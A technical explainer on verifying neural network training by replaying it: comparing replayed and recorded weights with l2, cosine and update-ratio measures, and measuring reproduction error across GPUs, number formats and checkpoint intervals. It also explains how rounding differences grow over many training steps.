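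Unlike the norms, cosine distance does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Three arrows at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have cosine distances of 0.29 between neighbours, but 1 between the outer two. If two verifiers' replays each lie within an l2 distance of 0.05 of the recorded weights, the replays lie within 0.1 of each other, but the verifiers can't add cosine distances in the same way.

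For two arrows of equal length $L$, expanding the square of $W' - W$ gives an exact link to the l2 norm:

$$\|W' - W\|_2^2 = 2L^2(1 - \cos\theta) \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_{\cos} = \frac{\|W'-W\|_2^2}{2L^2}$$

Cosine distance therefore shrinks with the square of the error, so an error ten times smaller gives a cosine distance a hundred times smaller. Applying this to a real network requires the length of its weight vector, which can be calculated from another set of measurements.

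### The reference distance

An l2 error of 0.05 is hard to interpret on its own. This problem affects both *Proof-of-Learning* and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a plan for verifying that large training runs follow rules. In the 2023 plan, the verifier checks that the raw l2 distance is below a limit that depends on the reproduction noise and the number of steps. That limit would mean something different for every model.

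Jia and colleagues provide a reference distance against which to compare the reproduction error. They train two models of the same design on the same data, but give each its own order of batches and its own starting weights, drawn by the same method. The distance between the finished models is roughly what one would expect between models trained by two unrelated parties. A reproduction error close to this distance would give no reason to think that the replayed and recorded weights came from the same training run.

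They measured it for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and for the larger ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes:

| Measure | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| l1 | 27,204.55 (± 57.384) | 189,093.15 (± 558.821) |
| l2 | 71.431 (± 0.243) | 58.17 (± 0.142) |
| l-infinity | 2.678 (± 0.267) | 0.898 (± 0.135) |
| Cosine distance | 0.83 (± 0.005) | 0.847 (± 0.003) |

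Dividing the l1 figure for ResNet-20 by its 270,000 weights shows that a weight differs by about 0.10 on average between two independent models. The largest difference, which is the l-infinity figure, is more than 25 times that. The l-infinity figure is a rather unreliable measure because it varies by 10%, while the l2 figure varies by 0.3%, probably because it depends on a single weight in each pair of models.

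The reference distance for one network does not predict the distance for another. By the inequality between l1 and l2, ResNet-50 must have at least 10.6 million weights, about 40 times as many as ResNet-20, but its l2 reference distance is smaller. A verifier therefore has to measure the distance again for each design and dataset, which requires at least one more complete training run. That run takes little compute for ResNet-20 but an impractical amount for a large language model.

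The l2 and cosine figures together give the length of the weight vector. If both ResNet-20 models have length $L$, then

$$L = \frac{71.431}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.83}} \approx 55$$

It is reasonable to assume equal lengths for two models trained by the same recipe, but lengths of 50 and 60 would fit the two figures equally well.

A cosine distance of 0.83 corresponds to an angle of 80 degrees. Two random directions in 270,000 dimensions are almost always within half a degree of a right angle, so even independently trained models have weights that overlap slightly. Part of the overlap may come from weights that start at the same value in every run, such as the scale factors in normalisation layers, which usually start at 1.

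### Why cosine distance reads as zero

With a length of 55, the l2 error of 0.052 from the earlier example gives a cosine distance of about 0.00000044. Dividing each by its reference distance gives 0.0007 for the l2 error and 0.0000005 for the cosine distance, which round to 0.001 and 0.000 at three decimal places. The single-step results of Jia and colleagues have the same pattern, with 0.001 for each norm and zero for the cosine, so the zero does not mean that the weights matched.

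Rounding can also turn a small cosine distance into exactly zero. Just below 1, neighbouring FP32 values are about 0.00000006 apart. For a weight vector of length 55, any l2 error below about 0.013 gives a cosine that rounds to exactly 1, even if every step before the final rounding is exact. A verifier who uses cosine distance should calculate it in a 64-bit format.

Multiplying every weight by 1.1 in a vector with an l2 norm of 55 gives an l2 distance of 5.5 but a cosine distance of zero, because the direction doesn't change. A verifier could make a similar error in practice by omitting AdamW's weight decay when replaying one step. That error is almost exactly parallel to the weight vector, so the norms measure all of it but the cosine distance hardly changes.

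Fine-tuning makes the problem worse. Xia and colleagues study LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights $W_0$ and trains two small matrices, $A$ and $B$, whose product is added to $W_0$. If a verifier compares complete models, the frozen weights add nothing to the error but greatly increase the length $L$, which pushes the cosine distance even closer to zero. Comparing only $A$ and $B$ avoids this but can overstate the difference, because doubling $B$ and halving $A$ changes both matrices without changing their product or the model's behaviour.

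Cosine distance is far more useful for comparing updates than for comparing weights. Let $W_0$ now stand for the weights at the starting checkpoint. The recorded update is $u = W - W_0$ and the replayed update is $u' = W' - W_0$. Both start from the same weights, so $u' - u$ is the same error $e$ as before. But updates are much shorter than weight vectors, so the same error turns them through a larger angle. If the recorded update has length 0.5 and an error of length 0.052 is at right angles to it, the cosine distance between the updates is 0.0054, about 12,000 times the cosine distance between the weights.

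The cosine distance between updates shrinks with the square of the error and ignores scale. If a trainer used half the stated learning rate for one step of plain gradient descent, the recorded update would still point in the right direction, so the cosine distance would be zero.

### Dividing by the size of the update

Instead of dividing the error by the reference distance, a verifier can divide it by how far the weights moved. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, a framework for checking training in scientific work, divide by the length of the replayed update. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide by the average length of the two updates:

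$$r = \frac{\|u'-u\|_2}{\|u'\|_2} \qquad\qquad \bar r = \frac{\|u'-u\|_2}{\tfrac12\left(\|u\|_2 + \|u'\|_2\right)}$$

To see how these compare with the reference distance, take a ResNet-20 interval in which the replayed update has length 0.5, and vary what the trainer recorded:

| Recorded update | Error ÷ reference distance | $r$ | $\bar r$ | Cosine distance between updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
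| No movement at all | 0.007 | 1 | 2 | undefined |
| Opposite direction, same length | 0.014 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right angle, same length | 0.010 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Right direction, half the length | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Right direction, twice the length | 0.007 | 1 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Right direction, ten times the length | 0.063 | 9 | 1.64 | 0 |

All of these records are badly wrong, yet most are less than 2% of the reference distance from the replayed weights, because the update itself is less than 1% of that distance. The reference distance is useful for judging whether two models are related, but two checkpoints a few steps apart are related whatever the trainer did in between. Dividing the error by the size of the update instead tests whether the trainer did the work in this interval.

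As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an interval that the trainer never computed has an $r$ of exactly 1, because the recorded weights are off by the whole movement. Partly skipped intervals fall between that value and the $r$ of a fully computed interval. In one of their experiments, the trainer computed 35 of 50 steps and $r$ was 0.58, although only 30% of the steps were missing. Training steps partly cancel one another, so distance grows more slowly than the number of steps. If the steps had equal length and unrelated directions, the missing 15 would account for the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55, of the movement.

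The ratio $\bar r$ never exceeds 2, and it has the same value for an update half the right length as for one twice the right length. The ratio $r$ has no upper limit and penalises overlong records more heavily. For small errors, the two ratios are almost identical.

Unlike the reference distance, both ratios have a divisor that changes during training. If updates shrink towards the end of a run and rounding errors don't shrink as fast, an honest trainer's ratio goes up. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes a scheme that avoids this problem. A GPU computes gradients for privacy-preserving training, a shielded part of another processor recomputes them, and the verifier divides the l2 distance between the two gradients by a fixed bound. This needs no extra training run, but it doesn't account for how large the gradient is at a given step.

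### From a small ratio to a small angle

A verifier who has checked the ratio $r$ does not need to check the angle between the updates separately. Draw the replayed update $u'$ as an arrow, and around its tip draw a sphere whose radius is $r$ times the arrow's length. The recorded update starts from the same point, and its tip lies on the sphere. If $r$ is less than 1, the angle between the arrows is widest when the recorded update just grazes the sphere. At that point it meets the sphere's radius at a right angle, which makes a right-angled triangle with $u'$ as its longest side. Hence

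$$\sin\theta \le r \qquad\text{and}\qquad d_{\cos}(u, u') \le 1 - \sqrt{1-r^2}$$

With a ratio of 0.1, the updates are at most 5.7 degrees apart, their cosine distance is at most 0.005, and the recorded update's length is within 10% of the replayed update's. At a given angle $\theta$, the ratio used by Choi and colleagues, $\bar r$, is smallest when the updates have equal length. That minimum is $2\sin(\theta/2)$, so the cosine distance is at most $\bar r^2/2$.

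A small cosine distance does not guarantee a small ratio. Three records in the table have a cosine distance of zero and ratios between 0.5 and 9. Checking the cosine distance adds no protection to a strict limit on the ratio, but it can help explain a failure. A large ratio with a small angle suggests a wrong learning rate, while a large angle suggests wrong data or a wrong starting state.

The bound applies to the update as a whole, not to each weight. If the update has length 0.5, an error of 0.052 in a single weight gives a ratio of about 0.1, and so does an error of the same length spread over all 270,000 weights.

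### The largest error in a run

Each interval between a run's checkpoints has its own reproduction error. Jia and colleagues divide the largest error in the run by the reference distance to get the normalised reproduction error. Nguyen and colleagues likewise take the largest ratio among the intervals they replay.

An average would make it easy to hide one bad interval. Suppose 199 of a run's 200 intervals have a normalised error of 0.001 and the other has an error of 0.5. The average is 0.0035, which looks harmless, while the maximum is 0.5. A verifier who takes the maximum over only a sample of intervals may still miss the bad one.

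The maximum depends on the number of intervals. ResNet-20 trained for 78,000 steps, so the maximum covers 78,000 errors with a checkpoint after every step, but only one with checkpoints just at the start and end. An unusually large error is more likely to occur by chance when there are more intervals, so comparing maximums across checkpoint spacings makes long intervals look slightly better than they are.

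It also doesn't measure how errors add up across intervals. Each replay starts from the trainer's recorded weights, which already include any deviation from earlier intervals. If a trainer nudged the weights by 0.05 in the same direction in each of 200 intervals, the maximum error would be about 0.05, or 0.0007 of the l2 reference distance. But if later training did not undo the nudges, they would add up to 10, or 14% of the reference distance.

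### Exact equality

The strictest measure is whether the bits match exactly. It allows no nudges of any size and needs neither a norm nor a reference distance. The verifier can also apply it to the entire saved state, including the Adam averages. The norms above compare only the weights, so two checkpoints with identical weights have a reproduction error of zero even if their Adam averages differ.

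Exact equality is also easy to check, because the two parties can compare 32-byte hashes instead of the 16 gigabytes of weights and averages in an OPEN-1B checkpoint. Calculating the norm of the difference requires both full lists of weights.

Xia and colleagues show that this is practical for fine-tuning in a controlled setup. They replayed 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Because their replay reproduces the whole computation, they can also check numbers the trainer reported during training. Their system rejected a false report of an update's l2 norm.

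A hash mismatch doesn't show how large the difference is. The hash changes completely whether one weight differs in its last bit or the trainer invented the whole checkpoint. This makes exact equality useless as a test of honesty on mismatched hardware. According to *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, a verifier who demanded it would reject every honest run in that scheme, because the recomputation runs on a different kind of processor. Even when the verifier expects identical bits, it makes sense to keep the full weights available, so that a norm can show whether a failed comparison reflects a last-digit difference or a much larger one.

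## How large the measured error is after one step and after many

In 2021, Jia and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of reproduction error. They trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, each for 200 epochs (passes through the training images). With batches of 128 images, each epoch took 390 steps and each run took 78,000.

Each replay used the same starting weights, order of batches and settings as the original run, so Jia and colleagues attribute any difference to noise from the hardware and low-level software. They replayed the training one step at a time, starting each step from the recorded weights, and they also reran it from beginning to end. They then repeated the full rerun with PyTorch's deterministic mode switched on. The table gives the normalised reproduction errors, as fractions of the reference distance:

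| Model | Measure | One step | Full rerun | Full rerun, deterministic mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | l1 | 0.001 | 0.974 | 0.582 |
| ResNet-20 | l2 | 0.001 | 0.955 | 0.569 |
| ResNet-20 | l-infinity | 0.001 | 0.769 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20 | Cosine distance | 0.0 | 0.914 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-50 | l1 | 0.002 | 0.903 | 0.903 |
| ResNet-50 | l2 | 0.002 | 0.815 | 0.816 |
| ResNet-50 | l-infinity | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.51 |
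| ResNet-50 | Cosine distance | 0.0 | 0.383 | 0.384 |

### What a value near 1 means

A value of 1 means that the rerun ended as far from the original as a model trained with different starting weights and a different order of batches. ResNet-20's full rerun came close to that, ending at an l2 distance of about 68 from the original, compared with 71 between two independently trained models. The angle between the weight vectors of the rerun and the original was 76 degrees, compared with 80 for independent models.

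An arbiter in an ownership dispute would learn very little from rerunning the whole training and comparing only the final weights, because the distance between them would be almost the same whether the claimant had given an honest account or had trained an unrelated model.

The rerun may still classify as accurately as the original. Srivastava and colleagues point out that models trained on different types of GPU can have similar accuracy but make very different predictions, so matching accuracy doesn't show that the weights match.

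The ResNet-50 figures are harder to interpret. If all the weight vectors have the same length, the normalised cosine distance should equal the square of the normalised l2 distance. This holds for ResNet-20, where the square of 0.955 is 0.912 and the measured value is 0.914. For ResNet-50, the square of 0.815 is 0.664, but Jia and colleagues report 0.383. The most likely explanation is that the weight vectors in the reruns were about 30% longer than those in the reference pair, which would be surprising if the recipe was the same. This is a reason for some caution about the ResNet-50 ratios, but the discrepancy is far too small to affect the contrast between one step and a full run.

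### The checkpoint interval

The measured error increases with the interval between checkpoints, because each replay starts fresh from a checkpoint and drift builds up over the steps until the next comparison.

Jia and colleagues found that the error stayed well below 1 with one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps. For ResNet-20 it was also lower than the error of the deterministic full rerun, so its l2 error was below 0.569 and may have been much lower.

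How fast the error grows between one step and the full run can't be determined from the two ends of the table. If 78,000 errors of 0.001 all pointed in the same direction, they would add up to 78 times the reference distance. The actual error stopped near 1 because the weight vectors have limited length. For ResNet-20, that length is an estimated 55, so two vectors at right angles would be only 78 apart, and unrelated models are already 71 apart. The full rerun therefore shows that the error came close to its ceiling but not when, and a run half as long might have given much the same figure.

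Saving checkpoints less often greatly reduces storage. ResNet-20 takes up about 1.1 megabytes in FP32, so saving it after every step would take 84 gigabytes, while saving it once per epoch takes 0.2 gigabytes. A ResNet-50 with 23 million weights would take about 7 terabytes and 18 gigabytes, respectively. Jia and colleagues note that trainers commonly save once per epoch anyway, in which case the scheme needs no extra checkpoints.

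The drawback is that a verifier can't check less than one interval. Checking one interval in each epoch takes 200 steps of computation if the trainer saved every step, but requires repeating all 78,000 steps if the trainer saved once per epoch.

### Why deterministic mode did not bring the error to zero

PyTorch's deterministic mode reduced ResNet-20's l2 error from 0.955 to 0.569 but made no difference to ResNet-50's. Jia and colleagues suspected that the main source of randomness in ResNet-50 lay outside the operations the mode controls. They also reported that the mode slowed training considerably and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

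There is no obvious reason why adding numbers in a fixed order should lower accuracy, so the deterministic runs may have differed from the ordinary runs in some other way. Their l2 and cosine figures imply weight vectors about 16% shorter than in the ordinary runs, which would reduce the l2 distance even at the same angle. But the angle also fell, from 76 to 52 degrees, so the deterministic reruns did end up closer to the originals.

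Fang, Jia and colleagues gave a simpler reason for the remaining error in a 2022 note, *Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?* The original training and the replay had run on two different machines, and deterministic mode fixes the order of operations only within a single machine.

They were responding to another group's results, in which the errors of honest replays were about ten times smaller. In their own experience, errors that small appeared only when one machine did both the training and the replay. They inferred that the other group had used a single machine, but they didn't have that group's code, so the factor of ten is a rough, uncontrolled comparison.

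Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, ran a controlled version. They trained LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits, on an RTX 4090 and on a Tesla V100, two NVIDIA GPUs of different generations. They then replayed every step from the recorded weights, ten times over, on each GPU. These are the largest l2 errors, to the nearest power of ten and without dividing by a reference distance:

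| Setting | Replay on the same GPU | Replay on the other GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mode | 0.00000001 | 0.0000001 |
| Deterministic mode | 0 | 0.000001 |

In ordinary mode, the error was again about ten times larger when the GPU changed. Deterministic mode removed the error on the same GPU but increased it between the two GPUs. This shows that deterministic mode can fail to help when the hardware differs, as it did with ResNet-50, but one small network is not enough to show that it usually makes the error larger.

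A training run can be reproduced exactly on another machine if the chips are the same model. In *Training and Inference Dynamics of PLDR-LLMs* (2026), the researchers trained two small language models for 2,048 steps each and then repeated both runs from their random seeds. One of the repeats ran on a second RTX 4090. All the losses matched to the last bit, as did the hashes of the final weights and Adam averages.

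Srivastava and colleagues found a similar result with larger networks. They trained a ResNet-50 for 100 epochs (about 78,000 steps at their batch size) and fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Repeated runs on the same type of GPU were identical. The l2 distance between the weights from runs on different types (the A40, the TITAN Xp and the RTX 2080 Ti) kept growing during training.

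Jia and colleagues concluded that a verifier cannot reproduce an entire training run. These later results limit that conclusion to cases where the hardware or software doesn't match, or where something in the run still varies.

### One step in other networks and number formats

Suliman and colleagues also measured single-step errors on four kinds of network, all with a learning rate of 0.01. In FP32, on the GPU that did the original training, no l2 error was larger than about 0.000001. The largest came from a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trained on film reviews. It has about 658,000 weights, while an image model with a smaller error has 5.7 million. Varying the batch size from 50 to 2,000 changed the error by at most a factor of ten.

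The number format mattered much more. They repeated the measurements with mixed precision, in which part of the arithmetic uses a 16-bit format:

| Network and data | Weights | Largest l2 error, FP16 | Largest l2 error, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, census records | 1,601 | 0.0000042 | 0.00012 |
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 61,706 | 0.0000090 | 0.000066 |
| Transformer, film reviews | 657,758 | 0.000047 | – |
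| VGGmini, CIFAR-10 | 5,742,986 | 0.000074 | 0.00060 |

For LeNet, the error was several thousand times larger in BF16 than in FP32. Every honest BF16 run would fail under a tolerance set for FP32, while a tolerance set for BF16 would let a dishonest trainer using FP32 deviate much further without being detected.

These figures are hard to reconcile with the one-step error in the 2021 experiments. For ResNet-20, 0.001 of the reference distance is an l2 error of about 0.07, which is about 70,000 times the largest FP32 error that Suliman and colleagues found and more than 100 times their largest BF16 error. The l1 figure implies that the average weight was off by about 0.0001 after one step, whereas neighbouring FP32 values around 0.1, a typical size for these weights, are less than 0.00000001 apart.

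Ordinary FP32 rounding seems unlikely to have caused all of that. Several other things could have contributed:

- Jia and colleagues report the largest error among 78,000 steps, with an uncertainty as large as the figure itself, so one unusual step could dominate it.
- They may have used a higher learning rate than 0.01 for part of the run.
- They describe saving checkpoints in a 16-bit format to halve the storage. That would shift a weight near 0.1 by up to 0.00003.
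- The replay may not have restored everything the original step used, such as a running average of past gradients.

If the replay lacked part of the optimizer's state, the error would be about as large as the update. Dividing the error by the length of the update, as Nguyen and colleagues do, would reveal this. A careful replay can probably achieve a much smaller one-step error than the one from 2021.

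### Ten GPUs and intervals of up to 4,000 steps

Su and colleagues made the broadest recent measurements of honest replay in their 2026 study of OVIG. They used four models:

- Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers
- BERT-large, an older language model, on news articles
- ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10
- Stable Diffusion v1.5, an image generator, on captioned photographs

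They replayed the training on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. The NVIDIA chips included the A100, the RTX 5090 and the L4, a small data-centre card.

OVIG compares gradients instead of weights, so its errors can't be compared directly with those from 2021. Most of the Qwen tests compared gradients for a single matrix near the end of the model.

To find out how much honest runs can differ, Su and colleagues replayed the first 100 steps on the different GPUs. For each gradient entry, they kept the largest difference on any device at any step, and they used these to set a limit for each percentile. They then checked the next 3,000 honest steps against the limits. Absolute differences exceeded a limit most often for ResNet-152, in six steps (0.2%). Relative differences did so most often for Stable Diffusion, in 13 steps (0.433%).

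The differences measured over 100 early steps were enough to bound those at nearly all later steps. Differences between honest runs were usually largest at the start of training and then shrank. With Qwen3-4B and intervals of 200 steps, the absolute limits at the 30th, 50th and 90th percentiles did not rise noticeably after the first ten of 80 intervals.

The effect of deliberate changes gives a sense of how small these differences are. Su and colleagues altered single steps in four ways and compared the resulting gradient differences with a limit three times as large as the honest one. The table shows the typical difference as a multiple of that enlarged limit:

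| Change to the step | Qwen3-4B | BERT-large | ResNet-152 | Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave out a tenth of the batch | 39,000 | 22,000 | 1,300 | 180,000 |
| Reuse a gradient from an earlier step | 300,000 | 64,000 | 8,300 | 2,400,000 |
| Compute in FP16 instead of FP32 | 9,500 | 2,200 | 13,000 | 22,000 |
| Alter part of the input | 720 | 1,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

For the two language models, altering the input by only one token produced a difference hundreds of times the enlarged limit. After one step, the variation between GPUs in honest runs was tiny compared with the effect of any of these changes.

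Su and colleagues also tested intervals of 100, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. They altered 200 of the 1,000 intervals in each test, and the enlarged limits rejected none of the unaltered ones. But they calibrated separate limits for each interval length, so the error may still have grown as the intervals got longer.

Another of their experiments suggests that the error in the weights did grow. They set an l2 tolerance equal to the largest distance between honest replays. Then they had a dishonest trainer push the model towards wrong answers on 100 chosen examples, as hard as the tolerance allowed. With Qwen3-4B, the trainer changed none of the answers with intervals of one or five steps, 13% with 100 steps, 31% with 400 and all of them with 2,000. Under the gradient limits, it changed none at any length. Longer intervals may also have helped the attack in other ways, so the percentages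 are only indirect evidence of how fast the honest error grows.

The training data sometimes affected the error more than the GPU did. In another test of single steps, the original training ran on an RTX PRO 4000 and the replays ran on three other NVIDIA GPUs. All 1,000 honest steps on each of those three GPUs passed enlarged limits calibrated on any one of them. But 11 of 1,000 honest steps on Alpaca failed limits calibrated on mathematics problems, while none on mathematics failed limits calibrated on Alpaca. These tests used plain gradient descent with no running averages.

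### From small image models to large language models

The advice to save a checkpoint once per epoch does not suit language models. An epoch on CIFAR-10 is 390 steps, but developers often train a large language model on most of its text only once, so one checkpoint per epoch could mean a single checkpoint at the end of training. A verifier has to choose the checkpoint interval in steps, and the 2021 experiments provide no evidence that 390 steps is a safe interval for a model thousands of times larger.

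Suliman and colleagues found no link between model size and single-step error, so size may not be the main problem, although their largest model had under 6 million weights. The number format is a more obvious concern, because large models usually train in BF16 or even shorter formats. Large models also train on many chips at once, so a replay can differ in its layout as well as its hardware. None of the small image experiments tested that.

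Adam can also turn a negligible gradient error into a noticeable one. Suppose the contributions to one weight's gradient cancel almost exactly, and rounding leaves 0.0000001 on one machine and −0.0000001 on another. After one step of plain gradient descent, the two copies of the weight differ by 0.0000002 times the learning rate. Adam's first step moves each copy by about 0.9 times the learning rate, in opposite directions, so they differ by 1.8 times the learning rate. Later in training, Adam's running averages reduce this effect, except for weights whose gradients have always been tiny. Errors measured with plain gradient descent may therefore be smaller than those in a model trained with Adam.

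Most of the direct evidence on larger language models comes from fine-tuning, including the exact replays by Xia and colleagues. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and usually moves the weights only a little, so two fine-tuning runs are likely to stay closer together than two models trained from scratch, even if the replay is poor. Rhyner and colleagues and *AutoParallel* both compared the losses of 8-billion-parameter models but not the weights, and two runs can have nearly equal losses while their weights are far apart.

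## Why small differences grow over many steps

Suppose a replay and the original run start from the same checkpoint and use the same batches, but one of them rounds a number differently. At the next step, the two runs compute their gradients at slightly different weights, so the gradients differ too. The weight update carries that difference into the weights, along with any new rounding differences, and the same thing happens at every later step. Whether the gap between the runs stays small depends on whether each step shrinks or enlarges the existing gap.

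### The rule for the gap

Let $w_t$ be the recorded weights after step $t$, $w'_t$ the replayed weights, and $\delta_t = w'_t - w_t$ the gap between them. Under plain gradient descent, both runs subtract the learning rate $\eta$ times the gradient $g$ of the same batch. Subtracting one run's step from the other's gives

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \eta\,[\,g(w'_t) - g(w_t)\,] + r_t$$

where $r_t$ is the new rounding difference at this step. When the gap is small, the difference between the gradients is approximately $H_t\delta_t$. Here $H_t$ is the curvature matrix, or Hessian, whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives how fast the slope for weight $i$ changes as weight $j$ changes. Therefore, to first order,

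$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t + r_t$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, derive the same multiplier without the rounding term. With Adam, the gap also has to include the differences in the two running averages, which makes the matrix larger and more complicated.

Along a direction in which the loss has curvature $h$, the multiplier is simply $1 - \eta h$, and there are three cases:

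- If the curvature is positive, the loss is shaped like a valley. The run further up the side has the steeper slope and takes the larger step down, so the gap shrinks. (This fails if the learning rate is so high that the runs overshoot.)
- If the curvature is zero, both runs have the same slope. The old gap stays as it is, and new rounding differences accumulate on top of it.
- If the curvature is negative, the loss is shaped like a ridge. The runs slide away from each other, and the gap multiplies.

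With a learning rate of 0.1, curvatures of 0.2, 0 and −0.2 give multipliers of 0.98, 1 and 1.02. The table shows the gap when each step adds a new difference of 0.0000001. In the last column, the new differences have random signs, and the figure is a typical size:

| Multiplier | 39 steps, same direction | 390 steps, same direction | 390 steps, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.0000027 | 0.000005 | 0.0000005 |
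| 1 | 0.0000039 | 0.000039 | 0.000002 |
| 1.02 | 0.0000058 | 0.011 | 0.0011 |

After 39 steps, the gaps in the three cases are hard to tell apart. After 390 steps, roughly an epoch in the ResNet experiments of Jia and colleagues, the largest gap is more than 2,000 times the smallest. With a multiplier of 0.98, the gap levels off at 0.000005, because each step then shrinks the gap by as much as rounding adds. With a multiplier of 1.02, half of the final gap comes from rounding in the first 35 steps.

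Saving a checkpoint every 39 steps instead of every 390 cuts the largest error a verifier sees tenfold if the gap accumulates, but about 1,900-fold if it multiplies. More precise arithmetic helps much less when the gap multiplies, because even if each new difference were a thousand times smaller, the gap would reach the same size only about 350 steps later.

The rule only works for small gaps. With a multiplier of 1.02, another 390 steps would increase the gap to 25, almost half the estimated length of ResNet-20's weight vector. Long before that, the two runs would be in regions with different curvature, so the first-order approximation would no longer hold.

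### Which case applies in practice

A real network has all three kinds of direction. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, measured them in a network with 4,810 weights that classifies small images of handwritten digits. They calculated how every final weight depended on every initial weight, so their results combine the effects of all the steps over 25 epochs. A small initial difference grew along about 500 directions, in some cases by orders of magnitude. It stayed almost unchanged along about 3,000 and shrank along about 750.

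So differences along most directions don't grow. But a rounding difference usually has some component in every direction, and the magnified components soon dominate the total. The linear approximation held for initial perturbations of length up to 1,000 along an unchanged direction, but along the most magnified direction it failed somewhere between 0.1 and 1.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) has the most detailed measurements of early growth in language models. The researchers trained three copies of a model with about a billion weights, using the same random seed, code and settings, but without turning on deterministic mode. Two copies ran on one machine and the third on another with the same type of GPU. After the first step, at least 93 of the model's 99 blocks of weights differed between any two copies. The l2 distance between copies, divided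 by the length of the weight vector, was 0.0000025. By step 100, it was 0.019 between copies on the same machine and 0.020 between copies on different machines.

That is a 7,600-fold increase in 99 steps, or about 9% per step if the growth was steady. Adding the first step's difference 100 times in the same direction would give only 0.00025. But trainers usually raise the learning rate gradually at the start, which makes each new difference larger. If the new differences grew in proportion to the step number and all pointed the same way, they could add up to about 0.013 without multiplication. If they pointed in unrelated directions, which seems more likely, they would reach only about 0.0015. Multiplication therefore explains the increase better, but these figures alone don't prove it.

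The training log recorded the loss to only four digits, so it was of little use as an early warning. The first visible difference appeared between steps 7 and 26, depending on the pair.

Faulty hardware provides another test because its errors vary widely in size. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues trained the same language model on a healthy machine and on each of 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's checks because they sometimes calculated wrong results without reporting an error. They used software that made healthy machines produce identical results. The weights on the faulty machines drifted steadily away from those on the healthy one, while the loss stayed nearly identical.

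Some machines made errors far more often than others, but the weights drifted at a similar rate on most of them. One machine's weights matched those from the healthy machine exactly until step 450, then diverged quickly. Ma and colleagues conclude that the shape of the loss affects the rate of drift more than the errors do, and that the errors mainly start the drift. This is what one would expect if the gap multiplies. It also means that a fault too rare for a verifier to notice in the training log can ruin a long replay of an honest run.

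### The entropy argument

In 2021, Jia and colleagues gave a different explanation for the drift, based on entropy. The entropy of a random event is the average number of bits needed to record which outcome occurred. They describe each training step as the usual update plus random noise $z$ from the hardware and low-level software. They assume that the noise is independent from step to step and always has the same distribution. Since the next weights depend only on the current weights, the settings and the noise, every step adds the same amount of entropy. For a given starting point,

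$$H(\text{path of } T \text{ steps}) = T \cdot H(z)$$

For example, if the noise had eight equally likely values, each step would add 3 bits of entropy. A run of 78,000 steps would then have 234,000 bits, or $2^{234{,}000}$ equally likely paths. Jia and colleagues therefore advise a verifier to compare short stretches of training.

Real rounding does not fit the assumption well, because it depends on the weights, the batch and the learning rate, which all change during training. In Su and colleagues' replays, for example, the differences usually shrank after the start of training. Without the assumption, entropy still grows as long as each step adds some unpredictability, but not necessarily linearly.

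The theorem has a more serious limitation when the noise is zero. Only one path is then possible, so the entropy is also zero, and the theorem does not cover runs on different hardware. Such runs can still drift apart, as they did for Srivastava and colleagues.

Entropy reflects the number of possible paths but not the distance between them. Suppose every step adds a random difference of up to 0.0000001 between two runs, and the multiplier is 0.98. The entropy keeps growing, but the gap never exceeds 0.000005. Suppose instead that a coin toss decides whether to change one weight by 0.0000001 before the first step, and training is deterministic after that, with a multiplier of 1.02. The entropy stays at one bit, but the gap grows more than 2,000-fold in 390 steps. Checking short stretches is still good advice, but the reason is that the gap grows.

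### Changing a single weight

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) tested whether a tiny difference grows during training. They trained a 14-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10 twice, using deterministic software and identical settings to remove other noise. In the second run, they changed the last bit of one randomly chosen weight in the first layer. Such a change could turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313.

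After one epoch, the accuracies of the two models differed by 0.18 percentage points. After three epochs, one model classified 41.27% of the test images correctly and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, both were about 90% accurate. Across 100 runs that each changed a different bit, pairs of models disagreed on an average of 10.6% of the test images. They disagreed on 10.7% when everything varied, including all the starting weights and the order of the data.

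The same change had almost no effect on a linear model, which has no hidden layers. Its loss has no ridges, and the altered run stayed close to the original throughout. Adding a single hidden layer made training unstable.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports a similar result for a larger change. Multiplying one weight by 1.001 early in training made runs disagree on 5.14% of test predictions, compared with 5.19% for runs with entirely different seeds.

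Kwok and colleagues examined when during training such changes matter. They trained a network up to a chosen step, made two copies, perturbed one, and trained both to the end with the same batches and deterministic arithmetic. When they perturbed neither copy, the two remained identical. Their main experiments trained a version of ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 for 25,000 steps. They perturbed the weights either in random directions or in the direction of an extra gradient step, with sizes ranging from 0.01% to more than 10% of the scale of the initial weights.

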